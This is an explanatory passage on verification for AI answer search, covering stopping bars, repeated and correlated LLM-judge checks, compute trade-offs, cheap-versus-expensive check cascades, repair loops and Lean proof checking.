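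Searches with this stopping rule ended after 8 to 9 trials, while those with a fixed budget ran for about 103. None of the searches that stopped early found a strategy worth accepting, and neither did four of the five fixed-budget searches with the same language model. Across all the experiments, 36 of the 37 searches with a bar ended with no discovery, whereas all 16 searches without one ended with a recommended strategy. On later market data, Gençay could not distinguish the return of any selected strategy from zero.

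The saving is easy to overrate, because only three searches used this stopping rule and Gençay never planted a strategy that worked. A rule that stops after eight attempts would have done just as well in these tests even if it could never find a working strategy.

The bar can also fall when it should rise. A new attempt with an exactly average score increases the count without adding to the total squared deviation, so the standard deviation *s* shrinks by a fraction of about 1/(2N). The multiplier K(N) grows by only about 1/(2N ln N), so at 30 attempts the bar falls by 1.2%. Adding mediocre near-copies of earlier strategies could therefore get a weak one accepted. When Gençay inserted 30 near-copies into recorded searches, the bar fell by a median of 0.18 on the scale used for the scores. Setting a minimum for *s* reduced the fall to 0.05, and never allowing the bar to move down eliminated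 it.

Candidates from a language model could cause the same problem without any attempt to manipulate the bar, because answers to one query are often similar. In the trading searches, a hundred strategies behaved like only six to eight independent ones.

The bar is also harder to apply to best-of-N, because a reward model's scores have no natural starting point like the expected score of zero for a trading strategy with no value. Measuring from the candidates' average score doesn't help. The bar is then the expected value of the best score, and the best of N bell-shaped scores exceeds that a little less than half the time, whether the answers are good or bad. The bar also allows only for luck, so a polished wrong answer that the verifier would overrate every time can clear it as easily as a correct one.

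## Another candidate or another check

When its best candidate may be wrong, a system can check it again before generating another. A new candidate adds a chance of finding a correct answer but doesn't change precision. Another check can raise precision, which is often very low on hard queries, but only if it catches mistakes that the first check missed.

### What independent checks would achieve

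Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and its verdicts on the same candidate are independent. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by 9, and each rejection divides them by 9. Three more acceptances than rejections therefore multiply the odds by 729. If 20% of candidates are correct, the odds rise from 1:4 to about 182:1, so about 0.5% of the answers accepted at that point are wrong. This is Wald's sequential test, applied to verdicts on one candidate instead of votes for different answers.

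| Rule | Candidates drawn | Checks | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or discard on one verdict | 3.8 | 3.8 | 31% |
| Accept at a lead of three, discard at three behind | 5.0 | 18.6 | 0.5% |
| Accept at a lead of three, discard at one behind | 5.6 | 9.1 | 0.5% |

*Average numbers of candidates and checks for each answer returned.*

Discarding a candidate as soon as its rejections outnumber its acceptances halves the number of checks and requires only 0.6 more candidates. Unless generating a candidate takes more than about 15 times the resources of a check, it is therefore better to replace a candidate that fails its first check and save further checks for those that pass.

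When 2% of the candidates for a query are correct, 84% of the answers accepted on a single verdict are wrong. Requiring accepting verdicts to outnumber rejecting ones by three reduces this to 6%, and requiring a lead of four reduces it to 0.7%.

### When checks repeat each other's mistakes

Real checks are far from independent. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, and a third of the answers passed at least six judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate of 50.7%, only about 15% would have passed that many.

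Shared mistakes limit what further checks can achieve. If 2% of wrong answers pass every check, precision on the query with 20% correct candidates cannot exceed 93%. A system that assumed the checks erred independently would calculate 99.5% precision after a lead of three, and its estimate would keep rising with further checks.

Extra checks can even lower precision. Let T_k and F_k be the probabilities that a majority of *k* checks accepts a correct answer and a wrong one. Iyengar proves that *k* checks lower the precision ceiling, compared with one check, exactly when

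F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

In other words, majority voting must multiply false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts. An example adapted from the proof shows that a rise in false accepts is not enough by itself. Suppose 40% of candidates are correct. Among the wrong candidates, 60% have a 75% chance of passing each check, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. One check accepts 47% of wrong candidates, and a majority vote over very many checks accepts 60%.

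- If 90% of correct answers always pass and the others never do, extra checks don't help correct answers, and precision falls from 56% to 50%.
- If every correct answer passes each check with probability 60%, a large majority accepts them all, and precision rises from 46% to 53%.

Both outcomes occur with real judges. On MATH-500, taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one increased false accepts by 5% and true accepts by 3%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, though its average hardly changed. The share of problems solved changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, the same change cut false accepts by 25% and increased true accepts by 7%. It raised success by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and by 4.8 with 64.

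Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for using more compute for checks in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. Their verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores two attempts at a terminal task side by side. Its accuracy at telling a successful attempt from a failed one was 74.7% with one evaluation and 77.4% with the average of 16. That is a gain, but a majority of 16 independent evaluations would be right about 98% of the time. Combining scores on three different criteria reached 78.3%, while the best single criterion reached 76.4%, so asking different questions may be a better use of compute than repeating the same one.

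A check is also of little use if the system can't replace a rejected candidate. With one attempt per issue on SWE-bench Verified, a fixed acceptance threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, therefore used no verifier for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts, and a stricter threshold for four or more.

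### Dividing a budget between candidates and checks

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured this trade-off for verifiers that write out their reasoning. If a system draws S solutions and checks each one V times, its compute is proportional to

S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Their fine-tuned verifier had a λ of 2. Eight solutions with 32 checks each therefore use as much compute as 520 unchecked solutions, which the system could put to a vote.

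Comparisons that count only solutions understate the compute that checking takes. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the verifier matched a majority vote using a quarter as many solutions but needed eight times as much compute. Beating the vote's best result by 3.8% took 128 times as much compute. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, matching the vote took four times as much.

Checks were most useful on hard problems, where the verifier's success rate was up to 30% higher than the vote's in relative terms. A vote stops improving after about 128 solutions, and it can't select a correct answer when a wrong one is more common, which a verifier sometimes can. Checks therefore become worthwhile once the budget is larger than a vote can use.

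For budgets of that size, Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is total compute. With 100 times the compute, a system would generate about 14 times as many solutions and run about six times as many checks on each.

Iyengar turned these exponents into a rule that starts from one check per solution at the smallest budget, and compared it with SPLIT. With real judges on MATH-500, the rule came within 0.05 percentage points of the best configuration in hindsight, about the same as SPLIT. On GPQA, the rule fell 1.20 points short of the best configuration, while SPLIT fell only 0.02 short. Always asking for nine verdicts was worse than the rule on both benchmarks, falling 1.69 points short on MATH-500 and 3.84 on GPQA. On GPQA, nine verdicts improved selection for a given number of candidates,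 but left too little compute for generating candidates.

The rule lost far more, 11.95 points, on MATH with a simulated verifier. That loss came from using a model that required too much compute for the smallest budgets, so it is not evidence against the exponents. As Iyengar notes, all these results concern how well the rule transfers to new settings, not the original finding.

### Using an expensive check only for doubtful answers

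A reward model can score an answer almost at once, while an expert may need an hour to read it. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study systems that run the quick check on every answer and use its score to decide whether to run the slow one too.

Suppose the initial score *w* is the true probability that the answer is correct. Let the loss be *c* for running a more thorough check, *A* for a false accept and *R* for a false reject. Accepting the answer has an expected loss of *A*(1 − *w*), and rejecting it has an expected loss of *Rw*. The policy that minimizes expected loss is to accept if *w* is above 1 − *c*/*A*, reject if *w* is below *c*/*R*, and otherwise run the more thorough check.

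With a loss of 1 for running the check, 10 for a false accept and 4 for a false reject, the system accepts candidates scoring above 0.9, rejects those below 0.25 and checks the rest. If the check carried a loss of 3 instead, it would never be worth running, because even at the most doubtful score, 0.71, accepting or rejecting has an expected loss of only 2.86.

The low-compute verifier's scores must be well calibrated for these thresholds to be right, and they must also separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A verifier that gives every answer a score of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated if 40% of answers are correct, but it doesn't help the system decide which answers need another check.

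Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that doesn't assume calibration. It adjusts both thresholds as results arrive to keep the rates of false accepts and false rejects near chosen targets. When the strong check finds a wrong answer that the weak check's score would have accepted, the upper threshold rises. If the score would not have accepted the wrong answer, the threshold falls by a smaller amount. The system also sends a few confident cases to the strong check at random. Without these audits, it could accept almost every answer without detecting the wrong ones.

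In tests on small Sudoku puzzles, a model proposed one digit at a time. Using the stronger, more resource-intensive check on every step solved 44.2% of the puzzles, with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The adaptive policy solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, and the weak check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest MATH problems, where the weak check's scores were less decisive, the adaptive policy reached 60% with two strong checks per problem, while using the strong check every time reached 63.5% with 2.8.

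The guarantee defines a correct answer as one the expensive check accepts, and it covers the average error rate over all decisions, not the rate on each query. It also limits the false accept rate, not the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With both error targets at 5%, if only 2% of a query's candidates are correct, 72% of accepted answers could still be wrong.

### Repairing a candidate instead of replacing it

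Coding agents often revise their current answer when it fails a check. A bad revision can break a correct answer, whereas generating a new candidate leaves the old one intact. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop of checking and revising with four numbers: the verifier's two error rates, the probability α that a repair fixes a wrong answer, and the probability β that it breaks a correct one.

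If the current answer is correct with probability *b*, another repair changes that probability by

α(1 − *b*) − β*b*.

This is positive only if *b* is below α/(α + β), so the system should repair below that level and stop above it. The verifier's errors don't move the boundary, but they make *b* harder to estimate. The boundary ranged from 0.29 to 0.95 in three of the test settings, so no single confidence threshold would suit all three.

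Wu and colleagues estimate *b* from eight verdicts per round and the repair probabilities from up to 300 labelled examples. The table compares their stopping rule with a simpler safeguard that keeps the old answer unless the new one gets at least five more accepting verdicts out of eight. In the rows marked "mismatched", they deliberately used an unsuitable repair prompt.

| Setting | No repair | Five repairs | Stopping rule | Five-verdict margin |
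|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3B, mismatched | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 7B, mismatched | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama 8B, mismatched | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

*Share of final answers that are correct.*

In the second row, the stopping rule beat five forced repairs by 60.6 points, but its advantage over making no repairs was small enough to be due to chance. Its main benefit there was avoiding harmful repairs. Where repairs worked well, stopping early lost three points.

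The rule failed with Llama 8B because the verifier accepted correct answers only 3 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The system estimated that the verifier rejected 8% of correct answers, but the true figure was 61%. The system therefore treated rejections as strong evidence of error and kept repairing answers that were already right. The five-verdict margin doesn't require this estimate, and it prevented nearly all of the loss.

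Forced revision also made programs worse in Gao, Yang and Yang's *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), which tested repairs to 30 HumanEval programs. The share of correct programs fell from 82.0% after one revision to 67.3% after two, although the share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%. A system that kept every version and could recognise the correct ones would have avoided the loss.

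### Proof checkers

A proof checker almost removes the need for a second check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, which compiles only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The false accept rate *f* in the earlier formulas is then almost zero, so precision is close to 100% however rare correct proofs are. If the model can produce a valid proof at all, more attempts push the chance of success towards 100%, and only cost limits the search.

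Checking takes compute too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes compiling Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof's 13 million lines of code needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug that could have let an invalid proof through, so its false accept rate is not exactly zero.

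A larger risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero makes the statement false, and no proof of it can compile. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code required *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive and to have a product of zero, no numbers would qualify, so a very short proof would compile.

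Repeated sampling can make this worse if the model writes the statement as well as the proof. Suppose 0.1% of attempts prove the intended theorem and 1% prove an easier one by mistake. A system that stops at the first proof to compile will return the wrong theorem 91% of the time. Fixing the statement before sampling and having an expert check it prevents this, and one check covers every candidate.

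OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026 shows why the statement needs checking. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and the three that OpenAI later withdrew over a sign error did not. But Xena counts about 38 theorems, out of the 290 with Lean code, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code checked the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw only that it compiled could easily have assumed so.

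Reading the statement can be a large job. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, announced by the company Axiom, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. It describes the proof itself as the strongest evidence that the statement is right, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove.

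Mathematicians may not understand why a statement is true even when they have a valid proof of it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which accompanied a further release later that month, OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.
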